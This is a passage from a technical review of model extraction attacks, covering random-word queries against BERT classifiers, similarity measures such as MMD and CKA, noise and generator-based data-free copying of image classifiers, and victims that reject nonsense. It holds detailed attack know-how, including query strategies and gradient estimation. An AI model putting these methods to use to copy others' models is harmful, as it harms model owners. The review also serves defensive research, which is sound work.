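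$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,u)]$$

The squared MMD is large when texts resemble others of their own kind much more than texts of the other kind. Suppose each representation is a single number, either −1 or 1 for real texts and either −3 or 3 for nonsense, with both values equally common. The average similarity is 0.57 among real texts, 0.50 among nonsense texts and 0.07 between the two, so the squared MMD is 0.93. Both sets have a mean of 0, so comparing their means would show no difference. With this choice of $k$, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

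### Separable inputs can still teach the label

A student can learn about reviews from nonsense inputs that its victim represents very differently, if the difference doesn't affect the victim's output. Suppose a sentiment victim's representation has only two entries, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Every real review has $h_1 = 5$ and every random string has $h_1 = -5$, so the sign of $h_1$ separates them perfectly. In both sets, $h_2$ varies between −2 and 2. The victim's logit is $2h_2$, which doesn't depend on $h_1$.

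The attacker's student has the same features, and its logit is $a h_1 + c h_2 + b$, where $a$, $c$ and $b$ start at zero. The attacker sends two random strings, represented by $(-5, 1)$ and $(-5, -1)$, and the victim returns probabilities that correspond to logits of 2 and −2. Training raises $c$ to 2 but leaves $a$ and $b$ at zero, because the two strings push $a$ and $b$ in opposite directions by the same amount. The student then gives a review at $(5, 1.5)$ a logit of 3, as the victim does, although it has never trained on an input with a positive $h_1$.

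If every random string had $h_2 = 0$ instead, the victim would give them all the same answer and the student would learn nothing about $c$, yet the sign of $h_1$ would still separate the two sets perfectly. A detector's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a student can learn the task from a set of queries. This fits the SQuAD results, where the classifier recognised random-word and Wikipedia queries almost equally well from the last layer, but Wikipedia queries gave a much better copy.

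The separation between random strings and reviews can still cause errors. Suppose the victim's logit is $2h_2 - 1$. Every query has $h_1 = -5$, so the queries don't determine whether the −1 is a constant or an effect of $h_1$. Gradient descent from zero splits it between the two, giving $h_1$ a weight of $a = 5/26$ and the constant a value of $b = -1/26$. Together these contribute −1 on random strings but +0.92 on reviews, where $h_1 = 5$. The student matches every answer it trained on, yet it gives a review with $h_2 = 0$ a 72% probability of being positive, while the victim gives it 27%. Training on random strings with varying values of $h_1$ would correct the mistake. Overlap along the direction that decides the label is enough for transfer only if the student doesn't also learn a false effect along the direction that separates the sets.

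The results from logits alone put the overlap at 17.6% or less on MNLI, but they don't measure overlap in the victim's probabilities, which decide the label. A classifier could easily tell logits of (2, 0, 0) from (12, 10, 10), although both give the same probabilities. Nonsense and real inputs also don't need the same distribution of probabilities, as long as the nonsense varies enough in the features that matter.

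Information about word order can reach a network's last layer without having much effect on the label. BERT-large usually gives an MNLI example the same label after its words are shuffled, even though Krishna and colleagues' detector could usually distinguish shuffled MNLI text from real text. Pham and colleagues found that models trained to recognise duplicate questions often label a question and its shuffled version as duplicates.

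### Why a t-SNE plot is weak evidence

Some papers compare real and synthetic inputs visually. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Data-Free Distillation for Text Classification*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2020) compressed BERT-base classifiers, the "teachers", into students with four or six layers, without the original training data. They had full access to the teacher, so they could start with random vectors in place of word embeddings and adjust them until the teacher confidently assigned a chosen class. They then plotted the last-layer outputs for these inputs and for real ones using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a page while trying to keep near neighbours together. They describe the two sets as overlapping "to a certain extent" but don't quantify the overlap.

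Groups that look mixed in such a plot can still be almost perfectly separable. For example, two clouds of points could have 768 coordinates per point, as in BERT-base. Within each cloud, every coordinate could vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If the clouds' centres differed in only one coordinate, by 4.7, a threshold halfway between them would classify 99.1% of the points correctly, the same accuracy as Krishna and colleagues' detector on MNLI. But two points from the same cloud would typically be 39.2 apart, and two from different clouds 39.5 apart, so a method based on distances may draw the clouds largely mixed together. The effect may be smaller for real representations, whose coordinates don't all vary independently.

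The overlap in Ma and colleagues' plot also comes partly from their method. A fine-tuned classifier's last layer tends to group inputs by class, and they had optimised each synthetic input to fall clearly into one class.

Their accuracy results are more informative. On AG News, which has four topics, a four-layer student trained on random vectors got 25.1% right, no better than guessing. Optimising the vectors raised this to 44.2%, and adding the markers that normally begin and end BERT's input raised it to 80.3%. The complete method reached 88.2%. Variety in the synthetic examples also mattered. When the starting vectors had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.35, the examples of each class clustered together and accuracy fell to 83.2%. Accuracy was also 83.2% with a standard deviation of 1, probably because the vectors were too unlike BERT's real embeddings.

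Random real words did much better than random vectors, with no optimisation at all.

| Dataset | Student | Random words | Optimised vectors | Original training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 6 layers | 85.4% | 90.4% | 94.1% |
| | 4 layers | 78.5% | 88.2% | 93.8% |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 6 layers | 93.9% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| | 4 layers | 77.3% | 94.1% | 99.3% |
| IMDB reviews | 6 layers | 77.1% | 79.8% | 87.0% |
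| | 4 layers | 67.6% | 77.2% | 85.9% |

A random string of words is meaningless, but each word in it has an embedding that BERT has learned to process, while a random vector usually corresponds to no word. These students started with some of the teacher's own fine-tuned layers, an advantage an attacker lacks.

A later paper, *Prompting to Distill* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022), argues that inputs optimised only for the teacher's confidence can end up far from the training data and be of little use. A class label contains little information about grammar or how words go together, so it can't make synthetic text realistic. Ma and colleagues had GPT-2 write the training texts and trained a second model to choose the opening words. A six-layer student reached 88.4% on SST-2 when they rewarded openings only for the teacher's confidence, and 92.1% when they also rewarded openings on which the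 student was less confident than the teacher.

Ma and colleagues compared their generated texts with real reviews by counting words and did not examine hidden layers. Like real reviews, the generated texts contained more emotional words than Wikipedia. Shuffling the generated texts lowered the six-layer student's accuracy from 92.1% to 90.3% on SST-2 and from 86.9% to 85.0% on IMDB. They take this as evidence that synthetic text needs to make sense, but most of the text's usefulness for training clearly did not depend on word order.

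Similar results exist for images. *IDEAL* (2022) reports a large difference between its synthetic images and the test set. Even so, a student trained on a teacher's answers to those images scored over 65 percentage points higher on the test set than a network trained on the images without distillation.

### Text that only looks like nonsense

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined how language models process text that people can't read but that still has meaning. They shuffled the words of a real sentence and inserted exclamation marks. They then repeatedly changed single tokens, choosing changes that made Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B more likely to translate the string back into the original. A maths problem about starfish became a string that begins "lEach and: algebra dinner! absolutely 7".

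Other models could use these strings as well. Duan and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o, short texts about invented people and companies, then asked questions in normal English. The models answered 98% of the questions correctly from the original texts, 80% from the unnatural versions and 54% from the shuffled versions used as starting points. On simple maths problems, the figures were 88%, 54% and 27%.

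To find out what the models extracted, Duan and colleagues deleted one token at a time from the maths problems and measured how much Llama-3-8B-Instruct's last-layer vector at the final position changed. Deleting a token from the original problem generally changed it more than deleting an added one. They also compared, layer by layer, a model's representations of natural and unnatural versions of the same text as it processed a question about them. In the three examples they show, the representations became much more similar when the model reached the words specific to the question, so how similar two texts look inside a network can depend on what else is in the input.

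Picking out a few keywords doesn't fully explain the results. Duan and colleagues cut the original maths problems down to the 70% of tokens that most influenced a model's prediction. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 24% of these shortened problems correctly, compared with 75% of the unnatural versions.

They also tested whether models could learn from such text, using LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers. They shortened the instructions, then fine-tuned base models on four versions of the data that differed only in the instructions. The table shows average scores on MixEval, a collection of questions from many benchmarks.

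| Model | Natural instructions | Unnatural instructions | Random tokens | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.7 | 54.7 | 49.9 | 51.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.5 | 60.5 | 52.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.0 | 74.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Training on unnatural instructions lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. The models trained on unnatural instructions won 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of direct response comparisons against those trained on natural ones, as judged by GPT-4o, where 50% would mean equal quality. The scores without any instructions show how much of the models' performance came from pretraining and the answers alone.

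Random tokens did worse than no instructions at all because LIMA's answers respond to the original instructions and have no connection with the random tokens that replaced them. Random-word extraction can still succeed because the victim computes its answer from the random string itself, so the student can learn how the answer depends on the string.

Duan and colleagues optimised their strings to preserve a meaning, so the strings are not random, and many contain words from the original. The results were much worse when they excluded those words from the search. The study shows that text that looks like gibberish to people can still carry most of the information a model uses, but it doesn't show that a randomly drawn string will do so.

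### Measuring whether two networks are alike

Comparing a victim with its copy requires a different measure, because two networks may store the same information in different neurons. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Run the same $n$ texts through both networks, and put the representations from a layer of one network in the rows of a matrix $X$ and those from a layer of the other in the rows of $Y$. Subtract each column's mean. In its simplest, linear form,

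$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

You can also compute CKA by making a table of how similar each pair of texts is in one network, making the same table for the other network, and comparing the two. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between these tables. CKA ranges from 0 to 1.

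If each layer has only one neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons. Suppose the neuron in one network has the values −1, 0 and 1 for three texts. If the neuron in the other network has the values −2, 0 and 2, CKA is 1. With the values −1, −1 and 2 it is 0.75, and with 1, −2 and 1 it is 0.

Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it in only some directions can change CKA. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as there are texts, provided the texts' vectors are linearly independent. BERT-large's representations have 1,024 dimensions, so such a measure would be useless on a sample of 1,000 reviews.

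CKA requires each row of $X$ and the corresponding row of $Y$ to come from the same text, so it can't compare a set of reviews with an unrelated set of random strings. A classifier or MMD can make that comparison.

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which representations vary most, so two networks can also have a high CKA but differ in the direction that decides the label. For example, suppose two networks have two features each. They share one feature, which has a standard deviation of 10. Their other features, which decide the label, have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated. The networks' CKA is $10{,}000/10{,}001$, or about 0.9999, but their labels agree no more often than chance.

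*Latent-MOPD* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the layer. It compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student with six teachers before distillation, using the same mathematics, coding and logic texts. For three teachers from another model family, CKA fell to about 0.12 at layer 13 of 28, was high again from layers 21 to 27, and ended between 0.54 and 0.64. For the other three, CKA fell most at the final layer, where it was still 0.89–0.93. The paper warns that CKA alone can't determine which layers matter for transfer.

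*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared models trained on clean and noisy data, layer by layer on the same examples, using both CKA and cosine similarity. If noise only rotates the representations, cosine similarity can fall while CKA stays near 1. If CKA falls too, the relations between examples have changed. The same method would suit copied models well.

### The experiment that is still missing

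None of the studies discussed here compares a victim's representations with those of a copy trained on random words. Krishna and colleagues compared only the two models' outputs, and they applied their classifier only to the victim.

A direct test would start with a victim fine-tuned for sentiment, a copy trained on random words and a copy trained on Wikipedia text, all built from the same BERT. It would add a second victim trained with a different seed and the original BERT without fine-tuning. Researchers would run all five models on the same held-out reviews and new random strings, then calculate each model's CKA with the first victim at every layer. The original BERT is an essential baseline because models with the same starting weights may look alike even if the copy has learned nothing. CKA can miss the direction that decides the label, so researchers would also measure how strongly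 the models' logit gaps correlate on reviews.

If shared features explain the transfer, the random-word copy should match the victim more closely on real reviews than BERT without fine-tuning does, especially along that direction. The similarity could well be weaker in later layers, since Kornblith and colleagues found that image networks trained on different datasets were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones.

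To test whether this separation matters, researchers could find the direction in the copy's last layer that best separates reviews from random strings. They could then move each review along that direction to the random strings' average position, leave everything else unchanged, and measure accuracy again. If accuracy barely changed, that would mean the copy's labels hardly depend on the difference between real text and nonsense. Accuracy might even rise, as in the two-feature example with the constant of −1, where changing $h_1$ from 5 to −5 corrects the student's answer to every review.

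## Why does random noise work less well on image classifiers?

The image counterpart of a random-word query is a picture in which every pixel has a random value. Students can learn to recognise handwritten digits from a victim's answers to such noise, but they learn almost nothing about photographs. In *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020), a student trained on noise classified 72.2% of MNIST digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, two such students scored 11.7% and 14.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

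Random words seem to work because they activate many of the features that decide the label of a real text. If that is right, noise should fail on images whose labels depend on features that noise rarely activates.

### What random pixels leave out

A query made of random words has no meaningful word order, but each word is still intact, and one word such as "thrilling" can decide a label. A single pixel carries almost no information about what a picture shows. Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, whose first layer responds to simple patterns in small patches and whose later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as curves and textures.

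Noise contains plenty of tiny patterns and hardly any larger ones. Take images of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white with equal probability. A 3×3 patch has $2^9 = 512$ possible patterns and fits in 676 positions, so each pattern appears about 1.3 times per image. A 7×7 patch, large enough for a piece of a handwritten curve, has $2^{49}$ possible patterns and fits in 484 positions. In 600,000 images, a given pattern appears about

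$$\frac{600{,}000 \times 484}{2^{49}} \approx 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

times. A network also responds to approximate matches, so noise isn't useless, but a student will see very little of how the victim responds to curves. Random words have the same problem with pairs such as "not dull", but on SST-2 the single words carry most of the information.

Noise images are also nearly identical on a large scale. If each pixel's brightness is uniform between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is 0.29, but the average over all 784 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so about 95% of images have an average brightness between 0.48 and 0.52. A network that pools its measurements over large regions gets similar values for every image and will probably assign them all to the same class.

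### Copying a digit classifier

Noise works best against classifiers of simple black-and-white images. Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, attacked a small convolutional network using 600,000 images of random black and white pixels. They varied the images' overall brightness by changing the share of white pixels from 1% to 91%. The student had the same architecture as the victim and learned from the victim's soft labels, with extra weight on the rarer classes.

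| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Noise images in the rarest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.0% | 95.9% | 198 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 94.8% | 81.2% | 272 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 92.2% | 75.3% | 12 |
| Letters A to J (notMNIST) | 88.6% | 10.5% | 3,950 |

The rarest digit was 6: the victim classified only 198 of the 600,000 images as 6s. About a tenth of MNIST's test images are 6s, so a copy that never recognised one could score at most about 90%. This copy scored 95.9%, so it must have recognised many of them. It probably learned to do so partly from the small probabilities that the victim gave to 6 when it classified an image as another digit.

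The notMNIST victim spread its predictions more evenly across classes than the other victims did, but its copy labeled most test images as the same letter and did no better than guessing. Varied predictions from the victim are therefore not enough to produce an accurate copy.

Roberts and colleagues then tested whether local patterns make noise more useful. They generated images with the Ising model, a physics model of magnets, in which neighbouring pixels influence each other. A parameter sets the strength of this influence, and at zero the pixels are independent. A copy trained on a mixture of strengths from 0 to 0.9, with about a tenth as many images as before and less training, was 98.0% accurate on MNIST. A copy trained on independent black and white pixels was 76.6% accurate.

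Some of that gain could come from mixing several kinds of image. But in separate tests of each strength, the copies of the MNIST, KMNIST and FashionMNIST victims were all most accurate at 0.3. A moderate correlation between neighbouring pixels produces blobs and edges, which resemble pen strokes more than independent pixels do. Text shows a similar pattern. Shafran and colleagues found that a student learned far less from strings of random letters than from strings of random words.

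### When almost every answer is the same

*Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty, 2020) reports that a CIFAR-10 teacher put 49,971 of 50,000 noise images in one class and none in six others. A FashionMNIST teacher put 87% of 60,000 noise images in two of its ten classes, and an MNIST teacher put 49% in one.

With hard labels, the measure $G$ from the discussion of the victim's answers is the entropy of the class shares, and for ten classes it can't exceed $\log 10$, or 2.30. These counts give 1.61 for MNIST, 1.16 for FashionMNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR-10. A student of the CIFAR-10 teacher could therefore match nearly every hard label by giving every image the same one. The students received soft labels, which may add a little information.

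Nayak and colleagues argue that such an imbalance distorts the student's decision boundary, because the student is trained on too few images from the regions that belong to the other classes. To correct this, they keep drawing images and discard those whose predicted class is already full. Each class then has about the same number of images, although the images still look nothing like the objects the classes represent.

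The next table shows the students' accuracy on real test images. The photographs are pictures of house numbers from SVHN, plus everyday scenes from TinyImageNet to balance the classes. "Altered copies" means that training also used rotated, rescaled, flipped and speckled versions of the images.

| | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 99.3% | 90.8% | 83.0% | 79.1% |
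| Noise | 81.6% | 33.5% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| Balanced noise | 92.9% | 70.2% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| Balanced noise, altered copies | 95.8% | 74.3% | 67.4% | 18.2% |
| Balanced photographs | 98.8% | 81.6% | 64.9% | 45.2% |
| Balanced photographs, altered copies | 99.0% | 84.8% | 79.2% | 67.2% |

Balancing the noise more than doubled student accuracy on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. It also raised $G$ to its maximum of 2.30 for all three ten-class teachers, but their students' accuracy still ranged from 31.3% to 92.9%. Imbalance therefore explains only part of the failure on photographs. On CIFAR-100, the student trained on balanced noise reached 5.4% accuracy, although the noise was also harder to balance across a hundred classes.

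Someone who owns the teacher can easily balance the classes, but an attacker uses a query on every image, including those discarded. The teacher put only 1 of 50,000 noise images in one of the CIFAR-10 classes. At that rate, collecting 5,000 images of that class would take about 250 million queries.

Altered copies raised the CIFAR-10 result from 31.3% to 67.4%, a large effect that is harder to explain. Nayak and colleagues say that altered copies mainly help classes with too few images, but here every class already had 5,000. The copies give the student more distinct images to learn from. Rotating or enlarging noise also blends neighbouring pixels, which creates some of the local correlation that helped in Roberts and colleagues' experiments. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

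Results with noise also vary widely between studies. Student models trained on 60,000 images of uniform noise reached 81.6% accuracy on MNIST in Nayak and colleagues' study and 11.7% in Roberts and colleagues'. Both studies used small convolutional networks, so differences in design or training must matter a lot when the queries are this uninformative.

### Unrelated photographs

A student learns much more from photographs than from noise, even when the photographs' subjects don't match the task. A CIFAR-10 student trained on TinyImageNet reached 66.9% accuracy without any balancing of the teacher's answers, more than twice the accuracy of one trained on perfectly balanced noise. On this task, the kind of image mattered more than the balance of the answers.

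TinyImageNet may include some of the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, so Nayak and colleagues also replaced it with portraits of celebrities. A student trained on house numbers and faces together, with altered copies, reached 75.9%. It can learn to distinguish cats from trucks without seeing either, presumably because photographs of anything contain edges, textures and shading. SVHN, the house-number dataset, is a weaker test for MNIST because both contain digits.

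Queries that more closely resemble the original model's training data still produce a more accurate copy. Truong and colleagues tried to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. Queries from CIFAR-100, which comes from the same large collection of photographs, produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Images of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits at most 37.2%.

Task difficulty also matters. Truong and colleagues copied an SVHN victim model with over 84% accuracy using only random images. They suggest that digits need simpler representations, which a network can learn even from noise. This resembles the difference between SST-2 and MNLI. However, Yuan and colleagues got only 51% and 61% with noise on SVHN.

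### Learning from low probabilities

A student can learn a class even when the victim is never confident that an input belongs to it. Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, queried a FashionMNIST victim with real training images but left out all images of certain classes. In a stricter version, they also left out every image that the victim gave more than a 10% probability of belonging to a missing class. The table shows how many test images from the missing classes the student then recognised.

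| Missing classes | Other images all used | Only images with low probabilities for missing classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ankle boots) | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 90.6% | 75.5% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 16.9% |

In the strict version with one missing class, the copy recognised 86% of ankle boots, though the victim had never given that class a probability above 10% during training. Small probabilities can still differ by a large factor. If the victim gives "ankle boot" 8% for one sneaker and 0.08% for another, the "ankle boot" logit relative to the "sneaker" logit differs by about 4.6 between them. The copy can learn which features of a sneaker raise this relative logit, then apply the same weights to a boot.

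This is evidence against the idea that copying works because victim models give high-confidence answers to nonsense. In the word-weight example, too, each answer gave one exact equation, whether its confidence was high or low.

This evidence is limited because the victim could still classify a sneaker with very high confidence, and the queries were real pictures of clothing. With eight of the ten classes missing, low probabilities were no longer enough. Nayak and colleagues found less transfer to missing classes on CIFAR-10. Their student was 19.6% accurate when trained on 10,000 real images from only two classes, whereas a student that never predicted a missing class could have reached 20%. With the same number of images from all ten classes, their student reached 71.2%.

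### How much of the difference is pretraining?

Comparing these results with those of Krishna and colleagues exaggerates the difference between words and pixels, because their student models started from BERT, whereas students in the image noise experiments generally started from random weights. Text students without pretraining also did badly on random words.

Pretraining can matter just as much for images. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 real photographs to copy a classifier that identified 256 kinds of object with 78.4% accuracy. A student network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reached 78.1%, while the same network starting from random weights reached 20.1%.

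Without pretraining, the student's architecture becomes important. Zhang and colleagues queried three FashionMNIST victims with noise and trained three kinds of student on each victim's answers. When the victim was LeNet, a small convolutional network, a LeNet student reached 62.6%, a larger convolutional network 25.1%, and a fully connected network 23.6%. For all three victims, the student with the same architecture as the victim did best. Noise queries leave so much undetermined that the student's answers to real images depend heavily on what its architecture tends to learn, and that tendency is more likely to suit the victim if they share an architecture.

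A fairer comparison with text would take a student pretrained on ImageNet and train it only on a victim's outputs for noise images. The student would already have features for edges and textures, just as BERT has features for words. But noise would still reveal little about how the victim uses larger patterns.

### Searching for disagreement

Data-free attacks on harder image tasks replace fixed noise with a generator, a network that turns a random vector $z$ into an image. In Truong and colleagues' method, the generator $G$ and the student $S$ have opposite objectives:

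$$\min_{S}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L\big(V(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Here $G$ is the generator, not the measure of information used above. The loss $L$ measures how far the student's output is from the victim's. Training changes the generator to increase the loss and the student to reduce it. Once the student matches the victim on one kind of image, those images no longer produce much disagreement, so the generator has to produce other kinds. The images don't have to look like anything recognizable, as long as the student's output on them still differs from the victim's.

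Training the student requires only the victim's answers, but training the generator also requires knowing how the disagreement between student and victim would change if an image changed slightly. That depends partly on the victim's weights, which the attacker doesn't know, so the attacker has to estimate the change by querying the victim with an image and a slightly altered version. If adding a faint random pattern raises the disagreement from 2.00 to 2.03, the generator should produce more of that pattern, and it should produce less if the disagreement falls.

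Such an estimate is very crude because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and one altered version tests only one direction of change. Truong and colleagues found that one direction per image was still enough, because small steps in roughly the right direction add up. When they reversed the estimated direction at random half the time, the student never got above 20% accuracy.

The choice of loss also matters. The gradient of the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the student approaches the victim, so the generator gets little training signal. Truong and colleagues instead used the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' logits, a loss whose gradient doesn't shrink in this way. This raised the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.7% to 88.1%.

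The main drawback is the number of queries required. On SVHN, 2 million queries produced a copy with 95.2% accuracy, one percentage point below the victim. The 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 took 20 million queries, or 400 for every image in the victim's training set, and 30 million raised it to 89.9%. Krishna and colleagues used one query per training example. The two kinds of attack aren't directly comparable, but the difference shows how much a student has to learn from the victim when neither pretraining nor the queries supply useful features.

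Yuan and colleagues used the student's gradients instead of estimating the victim's. They chose class probabilities at random, adjusted noise until the current student gave roughly those probabilities, then queried the victim with the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, their copies reached 84.6% and 80.8%, compared with 11.7% and 14.5% for plain noise. The students learned to classify photographs from these images even though people couldn't recognise anything in them. The attack took about 750 million queries, which Yuan and colleagues priced at $187,500.

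### Image attacks in 2025 and 2026

The generator keeps changing the kind of image the student trains on, so the student's accuracy on real images can swing widely. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, reran DisGUIDE, a leading earlier method, on CIFAR-10. The student was 51.4% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% accurate after 8.8 million. An attacker with no real images to test on can't tell when to stop.

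The MetaDFME method trains two students, and trains the generator to produce images on which they disagree. If the students disagree, at least one of them must differ from the victim, so the attacker doesn't have to estimate the victim's gradients. To stabilize training, each round adapts a temporary copy of the generator to the current students. The permanent generator then moves only partway towards that copy, so it keeps what is useful across many rounds.

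After 10 million hard-label queries, MetaDFME reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.8% and 50.2% for DisGUIDE. In the third quarter of the CIFAR-10 attack, MetaDFME's accuracy averaged 81.5% (95% confidence interval ±0.25 points), compared with 73.4% (±0.80 points) for DisGUIDE. In the first quarter, MetaDFME's accuracy was also higher than DisGUIDE's, but it varied more.

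Nguyen and colleagues also reran Truong and colleagues' attack and got 59.1% on CIFAR-10 after 30 million queries, compared with the published 89.9%. They didn't rescale the victim's data to match the generator's range of pixel values, which may explain part of the gap. The success of these attacks seems to depend on details that an attacker might not know.

Other recent methods start from a generator that can already make realistic pictures. Thesia and Suthar (*DiMEx*, 2026) use Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on a very large number of pictures. They argue that an untrained generator wastes its first few thousand queries on images that are close to noise. Their method searches Stable Diffusion's possible outputs for pictures that leave the victim uncertain, then queries the victim with slight variations of them. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion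 models* (2025) also uses Stable Diffusion's images to query CIFAR victims.

The table compares DiMEx with a generator trained from scratch using Truong and colleagues' method. It shows the percentage of the copy's answers that match the victim's when the victim returns hard labels.

| Victim's task | DiMEx, 2,000 queries | From scratch, 2,000 | DiMEx, 100,000 queries | From scratch, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
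| SVHN | 52.1 | 35.6 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5 | 25.1 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 59.4 | 40.0 |

Realistic pictures help most when queries are few. By 100,000 queries, the generator trained from scratch has caught up on the ten-class tasks, but not on CIFAR-100. The figures for that generator are surprisingly high, though. Truong and colleagues needed at least 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a hundred times as many as Thesia and Suthar needed for 85% agreement. The set-ups differ, but the discrepancy is so large that it is hard to judge how much DiMEx improves on earlier methods.

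Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, argue that researchers have overestimated how many queries an attacker needs. They trained 180 kinds of copy of each of three CIFAR-10 victims. Using images from Stable Diffusion, a pretrained student and active learning, they made a copy with 78.5% accuracy from 10,000 hard-label queries to a victim with 93.6% accuracy. They used fewer queries than the victim had training images, while earlier data-free attacks had mostly used millions.

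The attack is data-free only in that the attacker has none of the victim's data. The pictures imitated CIFAR-10's subjects, and the student had been pretrained on ImageNet. Oliynyk and colleagues used 10,000 randomly chosen pictures to train a smaller student that had not been pretrained. It agreed with the same victim only 43.5% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a pretrained student given the same kind of pictures. The two networks also differ in design, but pretraining probably accounts for much of the gap.

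Oliynyk and colleagues think researchers have paid too little attention to the victim's accuracy. Their copies reproduced the victim's correct answers much better than its mistakes, even when they had the victim's architecture and were trained on 45,000 of the original training images. For the victim with 93.6% accuracy, the copy matched 98.4% of the correct answers and 21.1% of the wrong ones. A more accurate victim makes fewer mistakes, so a copy can agree with it more often without learning more of its peculiarities.

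They also found that an attacker who tests the copy on synthetic pictures would overestimate how well it works on real ones. After 10,000 randomly chosen queries, the pretrained copy of that victim was 95.1% accurate on held-out synthetic pictures but only 73.7% accurate on real ones.

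## What happens when the victim learns to reject nonsense?

If copying with nonsense works because the victim's answers contain information about the task, then a victim that stops giving informative answers to nonsense should be harder to copy. Krishna and colleagues tested this with SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the question-answering dataset. About a third of its questions have no answer in the passage, so a model trained on it can mark a question "unanswerable" instead of choosing words from the passage.

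The victim, a BERT-large model, marked 97.2% of random-word queries and 78.6% of Wikipedia queries as unanswerable, although it had not been trained on gibberish. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are ordinary questions that the passage doesn't answer. The table shows F1 scores on real questions.

| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
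| Random-word copy | 26.6 | 70.9 | 48.8 |
| Wikipedia copy | 67.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |

About half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a program that rejected every question would score about 50 overall, slightly more than the random-word copy. The Wikipedia copy scored 7 points higher than the random-word copy on the original SQuAD and 41 points higher on the answerable questions here.

The victim's answers became much less informative. One SQuAD answer about a 100-word passage can carry up to about 12 bits. If the victim rejects 97.2% of queries, the student gains on average at most 0.18 bits per query from seeing whether the query was rejected and at most 0.34 bits from the few remaining answers, for a total of about 0.5. The same calculation gives about 3.4 bits for Wikipedia queries.

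A victim can learn to reject nonsense without becoming less confident, since a model can be 99.9% sure that a question is unanswerable. The experiment therefore removed information about how to find answers, but not necessarily confidence. The random-word copy's poor performance is good evidence that a student learns from how the victim's answers vary, and that confident answers are of little use if they are nearly all the same.

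The comparison with the original SQuAD is imperfect because the victim changed along with the dataset, and its F1 on answerable questions was 8.5 points lower. The scores also don't show whether the random-word copy failed because it never learned to find answers or because it learned to reject questions too readily. It rejected 70.9% of the unanswerable questions. If it also rejected about that share of the answerable ones, it must have answered most of the rest correctly to score 26.6, which would mean it learned more about finding answers than its score suggests.

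### Training on examples of nonsense

A developer can also train a classifier to reject nonsense directly. Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with RoBERTa, using their nine methods of destroying a text's meaning.

The simplest method rejects any input for which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, and leaves the network unchanged. The second trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the labels when a text is meaningless, then applies a threshold. The third adds a class called "invalid" and trains the classifier to put meaningless texts in it. For the last two methods, Gupta and colleagues took half of the training examples and altered each one in all nine ways.

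The table shows each classifier's accuracy on real text and the percentage of meaningless texts it caught.

| Task | Accuracy before | Threshold only: accuracy | Threshold only: caught | Even probabilities: accuracy | Even probabilities: caught | "Invalid" class: accuracy | "Invalid" class: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.3 | 83.4 | 58.0 | 86.1 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 97.1 |
| MRPC | 89.5 | 89.5 | 36.8 | 88.2 | 99.4 | 88.7 | 99.8 |
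| SST-2 | 94.0 | 90.4 | 35.8 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 92.8 | 96.4 |

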